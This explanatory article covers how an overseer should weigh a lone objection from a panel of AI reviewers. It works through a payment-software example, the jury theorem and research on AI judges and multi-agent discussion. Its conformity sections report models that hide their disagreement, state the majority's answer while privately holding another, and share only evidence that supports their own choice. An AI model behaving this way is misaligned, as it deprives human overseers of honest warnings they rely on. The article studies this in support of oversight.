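# How much weight to give one AI adviser's objection when the others agree

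## The decision and the measures it needs

A panel of AI advisers is a set of AI models, or several copies of one model, that each judge the same question for a person who makes the decision. Companies use such panels to review software, grade other models' output and research business questions. Sometimes one adviser objects to a proposal that all the others approve. How much weight that objection deserves depends on how often the advisers catch real problems, how often they raise false alarms, how common problems are, and how much the advisers share blind spots. The mathematics for weighing such votes goes back to work on juries in eighteenth-century France.

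Suppose a company plans a change to its payment software. Four of five AI reviewers approve the change and one objects. One person, the overseer, reads the five verdicts and decides whether the change goes live. The company knows from its records that 2% of such changes contain a serious fault, such as double charges or lost payments, and that a fault costs $1 million once the change is live. Each reviewer has a catch rate of 60%, meaning that it objects to 60 of every 100 faulty changes, and a false-objection rate of 5%, meaning that it objects to 5 of every 100 sound ones. Without any review, the expected loss per change would be $20,000.

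These are round numbers for easy arithmetic, and the 60% is generous. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gave AI review agents 174 past code changes from open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a known bug. The best agents found about a third of the bugs, and the top two found 46% and 49% of the high-severity ones. The test did not include the strongest models available by then, so a newer reviewer might do better. But it also excluded bugs that a model had judged impossible to infer from the code, which probably raised the agents' scores.

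### Two mistakes

The overseer can err by dismissing a correct warning, which lets the change go live and loses $1 million, or by obeying a false one, which delays a good change and takes up engineers' time. A single reviewer can usually reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* describes this trade-off among radiologists. It also gives a reason to use panels, because pooling the readings of several radiologists reduced both missed cases and false alarms, with little further gain beyond about nine readers.

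Pooling still requires a rule for turning votes into a decision. A lone objection never stops the work if the majority decides, but always does if any objection is enough. The table shows the results of applying these two rules, and one in between, to 1,000 changes, of which 20 are faulty and 980 sound, assuming that the five reviewers err independently.

| Rule | Faulty changes that go live | Sound changes that the rule stops |
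|---|---|---|
| Stop if three or more object (majority) | 6.3 | 1 |
| Stop if two or more object | 1.7 | 22 |
| Stop if anyone objects | 0.2 | 222 |

The majority rule lets through $6.3 million worth of faults. The any-objection rule lets through almost none, but it stops about eleven sound changes for every faulty one. It is cheaper than the majority rule only if a needless stop costs less than roughly $28,000. Requiring two objections is cheaper than the majority rule unless a needless stop costs more than about $220,000, but, like the majority rule, it ignores every lone objection.

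So the best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that as wrongly accepting a proposal becomes more harmful, the number of approvals that the best rule requires can rise but never fall. Animals seem to follow a similar principle. According to *Collective Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups*, a few alarmed animals may set a whole group running, because failing to flee a predator is far worse than running needlessly.

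In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) measured both mistakes in panels of language models. They had six open models judge 492 database queries that the same models had written, and accepted a query only if every member of a committee called it correct. They tried every committee of one to six judges. The best single judges' acceptance rate was just under 40 percentage points higher for correct queries than for wrong ones. For a reviewer in the payment example, the gap is 95 minus 40, or 55 points. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries, but they also rejected more correct ones, since each added judge could veto a query.

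*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports the opposite failure. Three AI judges checked claims against evidence, and in 27 cases the evidence pointed both ways but the majority ruled for one side. In 13 of those cases, one judge had declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it. The sample is small, but in these 13 cases the lone judge was right to hold back, and the voting rule discarded its warning.

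### Kinds of objection

The reviewer in the example might return only the word "reject". The overseer can then judge that vote only by the reviewer's track record, which the 60% and the 5% describe.

The objecting adviser might instead give a reason that somebody can check. For example, it might say that the new code charges a card twice if the bank's reply arrives late, and point to the line responsible. An engineer can run that case, and once the result is known, the number of advisers on each side hardly matters. Some review tools already work this way. Anthropic's *code review* documentation describes findings that come with an explanation of why the model flagged the issue and how it verified it.

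A reviewer may also have information that the others lack. Suppose only the objector could read the log of past outages, and the log shows that a similar change took the payment system down last spring. Counting the four approvals as votes against the warning would then be an error, because reviewers who never saw the log can tell the overseer very little about the point in dispute.

Or the reviewer might object that the change keeps customers' purchase histories for marketing, and that the company should not do this however well the code runs. This is a disagreement about values, so no test can settle it the way a test can reveal a double charge. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) write in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that whether two drugs interact has a true answer, while whether a policy is fair typically has no answer that everybody must accept.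 They add that deciding which kind of question one faces is itself a matter of governance, and that people should not leave it to an AI system alone.

Objections based on bare votes, checkable reasons or private information all bear on whether the fault exists, so the overseer can score them as right or wrong once the facts are known. The measures below apply only to these objections. An overseer who records a values objection as a false alarm because the software ran smoothly has misread it. A bare vote can hide a values objection, which is one more reason to ask the reviewer why it objects.

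### The measures

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often changes of this kind have a serious fault, before anyone examines the one at hand | 2%, or 20 changes in 1,000 |
| Catch rate (sensitivity) | The probability that a reviewer objects when there is a fault | 60%, or 12 of the 20 faulty changes |
| False-objection rate | The probability that a reviewer objects when there is no fault | 5%, or 49 of the 980 sound changes |
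| Precision (positive predictive value) | The share of objections that turn out to be right | For one reviewer working alone, 12 of 61 objections, or about 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | How many times more probable an objection is if there is a fault than if there is none | 60% divided by 5%, or 12 |
| Calibration | The match between stated probabilities and how often the stated things happen | If a reviewer gives each of 200 changes a 10% chance of a fault, about 20 should have one |

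People easily confuse the catch rate with precision. A reviewer that catches most faults can still be wrong in most of its objections, because faults are rare. If it objects to 60% of 20 faulty changes and 5% of 980 sound ones, it makes 12 correct objections and 49 mistaken ones. The 20% precision in the table also doesn't take the other reviewers' votes into account. When four others have approved a change, their approvals are evidence that it is sound, so the probability that the objection is correct falls below 20%.

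High precision, in turn, is a poor guide to the catch rate. Pereira and colleagues also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google. Their AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers at the company mark fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. This is a claim about precision and doesn't show how many bugs the tool misses. It covers bugs of every size, and the tool finds something in 84% of large code changes, so the base rate behind it is far above 2%.

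Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is nearly useless here. Each reviewer in the example is right about 94% of the time, but a program that approved every change without reading it would be right 98% of the time.

The likelihood ratio is useful because it doesn't depend on the base rate. An objection from one of these reviewers is 12 times as probable when there is a fault than when there isn't, whether 2% or 20% of changes are faulty. Calibration matters once reviewers give probabilities instead of verdicts. In the example, where 2% of changes are faulty, a reviewer that always answers "2%" would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help find the faulty ones.

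### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for trusting the majority of a panel comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. An odd number *n* of voters answer a question that has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- Competence: *p* is greater than one half.
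- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on the probability that another is right.

Given both, the probability that the majority is right increases with *n* and approaches 1. That probability is the sum, over every *k* greater than *n*/2, of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. With *p* at 60%, a single voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of five 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 85% of the time.

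Competence has to mean more than being right over half the time, because an overseer can either miss a fault or raise a false alarm, and Condorcet's original theorem doesn't distinguish the two errors. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) showed in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* that a growing group can get both kinds of case right only if the share of votes needed to raise the alarm lies between the members' false-alarm rate and their catch rate. In the payment example that range runs from 5% to 60%, which includes one half, so majority rule would work with enough reviewers, but five are too few. With the catch rate of about one third that Pereira and colleagues measured, one half falls outside the range. A majority of five independent reviewers would then catch 21% of faults, fewer than one reviewer alone, and adding reviewers would lower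 that share further, even though each reviewer would be right on about 94% of changes.

Independence is even harder to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and methods. Language models also have a lot in common, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that one panel of nine was worth about two independent votes.

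Even where both assumptions hold, dissent is common. If the five reviewers err independently, about one sound change in five will draw exactly one objection. Sasahara and colleagues calculated that with 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will be on each side in about 61% of cases. A split vote therefore doesn't prove that the panel has failed. They also point out that the theorem covers only the majority's answer and leaves out the spread of votes that the user sees. They advise keeping a minority's warning of a serious risk visible even when the system presents one combined answer.

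### Panels in use in 2026

Juries of language models that grade other models' output are now common in AI research. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) credits the idea to Verga and colleagues, who in 2024 replaced one large grading model with several smaller ones from different model families. The jury agreed better with human graders and cost about a seventh as much. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic separately scored diagnoses by AI systems, and the researchers took the mean of the three scores. A single low score still lowers that mean, but only by a third as much as it would lower a score given by one model alone.

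Code review tools have gone further, both in discarding lone objections and in investigating them. When the software company Cursor launched its reviewer, Bugbot, the tool examined each change in eight parallel passes, according to a company account quoted in a forum post, *Bug bot efficiency*. A majority vote then removed any bug that only one pass had found, so a lone objection never reached a human. *Building a better Bugbot* reports that Cursor later replaced this design with an agent that it encourages to investigate anything suspicious and that uses tools and validation to keep the quality of its reports high. Anthropic's tool likewise has agents search for bugs in parallel and verify what they find, and a person still has to approve the change. Engelland (2026), in *Why consensus is not verification*, reports that developers now use majority votes for routine decisions and require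 unanimity for irreversible ones, which fits the calculation above.

Products that put one question to several models tend to show the user where the models disagree. Engelland describes Perplexity's Model Council as sending a query to Claude, GPT and Gemini and having a fourth model combine the answers, with disagreement as a cue to slow down. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a company blog post, announced Microsoft's Council, which runs an Anthropic and an OpenAI model side by side and has a third model summarise where they differ. The user also keeps both full reports, according to Microsoft's help page.

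*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) proposed using disagreement between models to decide when a person should step in. Three models judged the outcomes of 1,189 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on real events. All three agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.87% of those. Kota would send all the remaining questions to a human, including every question on which one model disagreed with the other two.

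## Collecting opinions before the advisers influence one another

Language models that read one another's answers tend to converge, and an adviser that disagreed with the others at the start often agrees with them by the end. An overseer who sees only the final answers can therefore miss the objection. The overseer should collect each adviser's opinion separately before allowing any discussion.

### The procedure

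1. Put the same question to each adviser in a separate conversation that contains nothing from the other advisers.
2. Record each adviser's verdict, its reason, its confidence as a probability, and the evidence it used, such as the files and logs it read. Leave this record unchanged from then on.
3. Give the whole panel all the evidence but none of the verdicts, and ask each adviser separately for a second verdict.
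4. Start the discussion. Each adviser should still see its own first answer, and the messages should not show which model wrote them.
5. Log every change of mind, with the old and new verdicts, the message that came just before, and the reason the adviser gives. After the last round, ask each adviser once more in private, and tell it that the other advisers won't see the answer.
6. Show the overseer the first and last verdicts side by side, together with the log.

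In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, which reports experiments on conformity, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) recommend the same basic order: agents commit to answers, the system aggregates them, and only then do the agents talk.

If all the advisers worked from the same material, asking for a second verdict only repeats the first question. That makes it a useful control, because models often change their answers without any outside influence. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions and picked out those on which the copies disagreed. When the researchers asked each copy to reconsider alone, 37% of the answers changed. The rate was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so each panel needs its own baseline. Without one, an overseer would mistake many changes that would have happened anyway for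 the effect of persuasion. The wording of the request also affects the rate. On a set of graduate-level science questions, a neutral request to answer again changed 9% of GPT-4o's answers, and a request to reconsider changed 17%.

### What the final verdicts hide

Suppose the five reviewers of the payment change talk before anyone records their votes, and the lone objector gives way. The overseer sees five approvals and can't tell whether the reviewers reached them separately. Of every 1,000 changes, 20 are faulty, and if the reviewers err independently, about 1.5 of those 20 draw exactly one objection. If every lone objector gave way, the unanimous approvals would include 1.7 faulty changes instead of 0.2, and a unanimously approved change would be nearly seven times as likely to be faulty. The company would let through the same changes as if it ignored all lone objections, but the overseer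 would no longer know which approvals had been split.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured how much discussion reduces independence. Three copies of a small open model discussed each question for twelve rounds. In a comparison run, the copies reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers. On questions where the copies initially disagreed, 94% to 99% of the groups that held discussions ended up unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups that didn't. By the end, the three copies were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters if they had discussed the questions, and 1.70 to 2.10 if they hadn't.

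Three rounds of discussion raised accuracy over the first majority vote by only about one percentage point in two of the three models tested, and the gain in the third was too small to be sure of. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than in the comparison run. When a group started with two copies against one and ended unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

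The reasons advisers give for changing their minds also deserve some suspicion. Batra and colleagues made models answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. When a model later changed its answer, this early answer already matched the new one in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. When models changed their answers while reconsidering alone, the early answer matched in 13% to 35% of cases. Much of the reasoning that models wrote after reading the messages therefore probably elaborated a choice they had already made. An overseer who has an adviser's reason for its original answer can check whether the discussion ever addressed it.

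### Giving way without being persuaded

An adviser that goes along with the others may still disagree with them. *Withholding* is failing to state a disagreement that one holds, and models do it often. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes an experiment that assigned opinions to eight models in 100 scenarios and confirmed in private that the models held them. In the group discussion that followed, 64% to 94% of the private dissenters went along with the group, depending on the model.

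Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for a model's abandoned view in its internal activity. They asked questions with an unstated middle step, such as which city is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer "Madrid", a model has to identify the country as Spain. Once the model had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. Ni and Zou then used a technique that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is close to producing, and checked whether the original middle step, here Spain, appeared among the top 100 candidates more often than an unrelated place did.

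Qwen3.5-4B gave in to the majority on 8% of questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25%, Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%. When the models gave in, the middle step behind their original answer still appeared more often than an unrelated place, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B and by 22 to 24 points in Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.6-27B. The gap in Llama-3.1-8B was only 3 points, but it rose to 25 when the researchers hid the model's earlier answer. A model can therefore state the majority's answer while still computing the middle step that led to its own.

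Ni and Zou caution that a model can represent a premise without believing it, and that a weak reading doesn't prove the model has dropped its view. The technique also can't replace asking early. When copies of a model debated freely, votes read from their internal activity were no more accurate than their stated votes after the first round of discussion, in any of the four models.

The same experiment gives a reason to keep each adviser's first answer visible to it. When that answer was hidden, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions, compared with 8% when it was visible. Gemma and the larger Qwen also gave in more often when it was hidden, but Llama gave in less often, on 71% of questions instead of 90%.

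### Conformity by model size and number of allies

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants repeated the wrong answer in about 32% of trials. When one actor gave the correct answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%. If AI models reacted the same way, one open objection would make other advisers who had doubts more likely to voice them.

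Soffer and colleagues ran a version of this test on 12 open models. Each model first answered questions alone, and the researchers kept only those it got right. They then showed it seven scripted peer answers, without reasons, and asked again. The table shows how often models switched to the wrong answer when zero to four of the seven peers gave the correct one. Peers who gave the correct answer are called "allies". Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

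| Size of model | No ally | One ally | Two allies | Three allies | Four allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 billion parameters | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 to 14 billion | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27 to 72 billion | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

A single ally helped the largest models slightly and the others not at all. The small and medium models stuck with the wrong answer until it was close to being outvoted. An overseer therefore can't rely on one adviser's open objection to bring out the others' doubts. The largest models resisted best, and today's leading models are even larger. But models with at least 27 billion parameters still abandoned about 7% of the answers they had just got right when peers disagreed without offering an argument.

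Group labels on the messages changed how often models switched to the wrong answer. The average rate was 13.3% when the peers had no labels, 16.7% when the wrong majority was labeled as the model's own group, and 7.6% when it was labeled as another group. The effect appeared even when the groups were just "Blue" and "Green". When the majority came from the model's own group and a correct ally came from the other, the rate rose to 21.4%, so models switched more often with the ally than without one. This is why the procedure removes model names from the discussion.

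### The critical withholding rate

Can discussion rescue a panel whose majority is wrong? Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, answer with a mathematical model built from four behaviours that earlier studies had observed:

- Withholding: an adviser that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, with probability *c*.
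- Internalising: an adviser that has withheld its view also adopts the majority's answer in private, with probability *a*.
- Reconsidering: an adviser that states its own view may think again when it sees others disagree. The probability rises with the share of visible answers that disagree, and equals *ρ* when all of them do.
- Correcting: an adviser that thinks again ends up with the right answer with probability *r*.

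The last two combine into the net correction rate, γ = *ρ*(2*r* − 1), which is positive if rethinking leads to the right answer more often than the wrong one.

Now take a large panel in which nearly everyone is wrong and a few advisers are right. The few gain converts by stating their view, at a rate of (1 − *c*)γ. They lose members who go along with the majority and then come to agree with it, at a rate of *ca*. The correct minority grows only if the gains exceed the losses. The two are equal at the critical withholding rate,

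*c*\* = γ / (γ + *a*).

Suppose an adviser facing complete disagreement reconsiders half the time (*ρ* = 0.5) and then gets the right answer 80% of the time (*r* = 0.8). That makes γ = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If *a* is also 0.3, the critical rate is 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. When advisers withhold 20% of their disagreements, the gains are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the losses are 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the correct view spreads. When they withhold 80%, the gains fall to 0.06 and the losses rise to 0.24, so the correct view dies out. Doubling *a* to 0.6 lowers the critical rate to one third. If advisers never internalised what they said (*a* = 0), the critical rate would be 100%, and withholding alone could not lock in the wrong answer.

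The formula applies when each adviser sees at least three others and compares its view with their majority. It covers only recovery from a wrong majority. If γ is positive, a panel that has agreed on the right answer keeps it however much its members withhold.

Mansuri and colleagues then tested nine language models in teams of four or five, on tasks that split the clues among the members. They measured withholding by comparing each model's public answer with its private one. They asked for the private answer in a separate query because a model that has just stated a public answer tends to make its private answer match. As the theory predicts, teams gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate exceeded their own critical rate. The pattern was clear on three of the four sets of tasks.

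Instructions changed how much the models withheld. One prompt asked for honest answers and said that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". Another told the models to avoid friction and said that their evaluation would include team cohesion. The first reduced withholding and increased the gain from discussion, while the second increased withholding and reduced the gain. Asking for honest answers is the easiest remedy an overseer has short of training models against conformity, but its effect is limited. Models that reason before answering stayed above their critical rate under every instruction. When the researchers replaced four models' public answers with their private ones, only GPT-4o-mini's teams gained more from discussion, because the other three models' public and private answers already matched.

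Those three illustrate a different failure, in which advisers say what they think but have already adopted the majority's answer. Turning reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting in one case, reduced this failure in most of the six models tested. It had no consistent effect on withholding, but the net correction rate and the gain from discussion rose in all six. The reasoning models also tended to share evidence for their own choice and leave out evidence against it.

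This seems to conflict with a result from Soffer and colleagues, who found that asking models to reason before answering cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%. The tasks probably explain the difference. Soffer's models had already solved each question alone, so reasoning let them solve it again. Most of Mansuri's advisers lacked evidence they needed, so the other answers were useful evidence to reason from. An overseer can reasonably leave reasoning on for the separate verdicts and test the discussion with it on and off.

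### Facts that only one adviser holds

Voting and discussion can both fail when the advisers know different things. Psychologists study this with the hidden-profile task, where all members of a group receive shared facts that favour the wrong option. In the simplest version, one member also holds the deciding fact, like the reviewer who alone could read the log of past outages. In other versions, several members each hold part of the deciding information. According to *Consilience* (2026), a meta-analysis found that groups discuss shared facts much more than unique ones and choose the right option less often than groups whose members all have every fact.

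In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) turned the task into HiddenBench, a set of 65 problems for language models. In one problem, four agents choose where to evacuate people. The shared facts favor West City, across a bridge, and East Town, through a tunnel, over North Hill, where a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. But one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. These facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

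Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best groups, made up of Gemini-2.5-Pro agents, reached 67%. Li and colleagues then tried several remedies with GPT-4.1 on three of the problems, where ordinary discussion led to the right choice 23.3% of the time:

| Change to the discussion | Correct choices |
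|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| An extra agent summarises the discussion after each round | 10.0% |
| The prompt tells agents to share all their information | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents plays an adversarial role | 49.2% |
| Two of the four agents play an adversarial role | 34.2% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts before the discussion starts | 96.7% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them, but they didn't bring them up. This is the reason to record each adviser's evidence at the start and circulate it before any verdicts. Disclosure is harder in practice than in the experiment, because a software reviewer may have read thousands of lines and can't know which ones the others have missed. Larger panels don't solve the problem, since discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

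Newer models can do much better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes hidden-profile tests in which four copies of a Claude model chose between two options in decisions such as hiring or buying property. In 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5, the most capable model tested, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models were right 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, because the facts every copy had favored the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so even the Mythos 5 groups lost some accuracy by having to pool what they knew.

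### Why trusting dissenters more is not enough

Responding to these results by telling advisers to take a lone voice more seriously would be risky, as a second experiment by Anthropic shows. One model made a series of 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts sent it partly overlapping reports, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the model that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find out by noticing when one report contradicted the others. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models, smaller members of the Claude family, fell to 62%.

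In the hidden-profile task, the group must believe the one member whose information conflicts with what everyone else thinks, whereas in the scout experiment the model must learn to disbelieve the one source that conflicts with the others. An instruction to trust dissenters more would help with the first task and hurt on the second, and the opposite instruction would do the reverse. Anthropic concludes that trust has to be conditional, as it is in courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness.

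Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so a model can improve at one task without getting worse at the other. To do this, it needs a way to tell good dissent from bad. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) includes a debate prompt that attempts to provide one. Under this prompt, each model reworks the key steps before reading the others' responses, then considers an objection only if it identifies a specific number, formula or factual claim as wrong. A model following this rule would consider a report of a double charge on a given line of code but ignore a bare "reject". A specific objection can still be a lie, so somebody has to check the claim.

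### When discussion beats separate votes

Discussion helps most when the advisers hold different facts. Before discussion, the groups in HiddenBench were right only 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model, and no method of counting their votes could have recovered the answer. Discussion also works better when each fact gives its holder a clear reason to object. Mansuri and colleagues found the least withholding on HiddenBench, where every private clue rules out one option, and the most on a set of medical cases where even the crucial clue was weak compared with the shared description.

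When the advisers have all read the same material, separate votes are usually enough. In an experiment by Hao and colleagues, copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions, and their first majority vote was right on 76.2% of them. Accuracy rose to 77.35% when each copy reconsidered alone. It reached the same figure when the copies read one another's full reasoning, but that used 57% more text.

A lone adviser who is right also has little chance of persuading the others in such a discussion. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o four peer answers and controlled how many were correct. The model was right 5.6% of the time with no correct peer answers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The overseer may therefore learn of a lone adviser's correct objection only from the record made before the discussion began.

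## What one objection is worth when advisers err independently

The overseer of the payment software now has four approvals and one objection, which the reviewers reached separately. If the reviewers err independently, the overseer can use a short formula to calculate the probability that the change has a fault. The objection raises that probability and each approval lowers it, so the result depends heavily on how likely the other four reviewers would have been to object to a faulty change.

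### The likelihood ratio of a lone objection

Call the number of advisers *n*, their catch rate *s* and their false-objection rate *f*. If there is a fault, the probability that one particular adviser objects and all the others approve is *s* × (1 − *s*)^(*n* − 1). If there is no fault, the probability is *f* × (1 − *f*)^(*n* − 1). Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of the lone objection:

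*L* = (*s* / *f*) × ((1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*))^(*n* − 1).

The first factor, the effect of the objection, is greater than 1 if advisers object to faulty changes more often than to sound ones. The second factor, the combined effect of the approvals, is then less than 1. To use the ratio, the overseer converts the base rate into odds (the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault), multiplies by *L*, and converts the result back into a probability.

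Engineers worked this out for networks of sensors. In *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987) studied a central station that receives only a yes or no from each sensor. They multiplied one such factor per sensor and credited the underlying rule to a 1986 paper by Chair and Varshney.

Multiplying the factors requires the reviewers' verdicts to be independent among faulty changes and, separately, among sound ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as independence given the state of the world. The verdicts will always be correlated across all changes, because every reviewer objects more often to the faulty ones, but the formula already allows for this. A misleading comment in the code that all five reviewers read would violate the assumption.

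### The payment example

Each reviewer catches 60% of faults and objects to 5% of sound changes. The objection multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.60 / 0.05 = 12. Each approval multiplies them by 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42, and four approvals multiply them by about 0.031. The combined likelihood ratio for all five verdicts is therefore about 0.38. The odds of a fault start at 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204 and fall to 0.0077, a probability of about 0.76%.

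Counting cases gives the same answer. Of a million such changes, 1,536 faulty ones and about 199,550 sound ones would draw exactly one objection, so 0.76% of the changes with exactly one objection would be faulty.

| What the overseer knows | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|
| Only the base rate | 2% |
| Four reviewers approved and the fifth hasn't answered | 0.06% |
| Four approved and the fifth objected | 0.76% |
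| All five approved | 0.03% |

The change is less likely to be faulty than one that nobody has reviewed, but about 28 times as likely to be faulty as one that every adviser approved. The second comparison matters more to a company that releases unanimously approved changes without further review. If it released this change the same way, it would accept an expected loss of about $7,600, compared with $270 for a unanimously approved change.

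Replacing one approval with an objection multiplies the odds of a fault by *s*(1 − *f*) / (*f*(1 − *s*)), which is 28.5 for these reviewers, whatever the size of the panel. But the panel's size determines whether a lone objection leaves the probability of a fault above or below the base rate. With one objection, that probability is 9.3% for two reviewers and 4.2% for three. For four reviewers it is 1.8%, which is below the base rate, so it takes three approvals to outweigh an objection from one of these reviewers.

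### Advisers that rarely object

Now suppose that each reviewer catches only 25% of faults and objects to 4% of sound changes. An objection multiplies the odds of a fault by 6.25, about half as much as before. An approval multiplies them by only 0.78, because these reviewers approve three out of four faulty changes. A lone objection among five reviewers has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which raises the probability of a fault from 2% to about 4.5%. Unanimous approval lowers the probability from 2% to only 0.6%, and eight approvals are needed to outweigh one objection.

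The overseer should therefore worry more about a lone objection on this panel than on the first one, even though the objector is less reliable, because the other reviewers' approvals are too weak as evidence to cancel it.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured rates close to these in *Beyond Consensus*. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece was valid. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, so their false-objection rate was below 4%, but they caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback.

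The judges objected so rarely that waiting for a majority to object worked badly. Jain and colleagues tried a "minority veto", which counts feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. It also gave better estimates of how much of each model's feedback was valid, with a largest error of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority. The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold, and another panel might need a different one.

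This result supports listening to a minority of four, but not to a single judge. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. If 14 independent judges each caught 25% of invalid feedback and wrongly objected to 4% of valid feedback, the chance that a piece of feedback was invalid would be 2% after one objection, 14% after two, 57% after three and 91% after four. The real panel did much worse. Its measured rates imply that only about 36% of the feedback it vetoed was invalid, largely because the judges made the same mistakes. All 14 judges accepted the same 26% of the invalid feedback, so no voting rule could have caught it.

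### Newer measurements

The judges in that study ranged from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5, and some newer models catch far more. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,019 recordings of AI agents attempting computer tasks. Human annotators had established which attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, caught 88.9% of the failures and wrongly rejected 8.9% of the successes. The researchers also picked out 284 hard cases, mostly ones the annotators had initially disagreed on. On these, Opus 4.8 caught 69.7% of the failures and rejected 30.2% of the successes.

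The table applies the formula to panels of five independent advisers with various rates, each time starting from a 2% chance of a fault.

| Advisers' rates | Catch rate | False-objection rate | Probability of a fault after a lone objection | After unanimous approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment example | 60% | 5% | 0.76% | 0.03% |
| Advisers that rarely object | 25% | 4% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o, all cases | 69.0% | 3.2% | 0.46% | 0.007% |
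| GPT-4o, hard cases | 17.2% | 9.3% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, all cases | 88.9% | 8.9% | 0.004% | Below 0.001% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, hard cases | 69.7% | 30.2% | 0.17% | 0.03% |

If five advisers as good as Opus 4.8 err independently, a lone objection is almost certainly a mistake, because the other four would almost never all miss a fault. The 0.004% figure is unreliable, however, because Sun and colleagues found that the judges tend to fail on the same cases. Disagreement also suggests that the case is hard, so the rates for hard cases may be a better guide. For advisers like GPT-4o, using those rates raises the probability of a fault from below the base rate to slightly above it.

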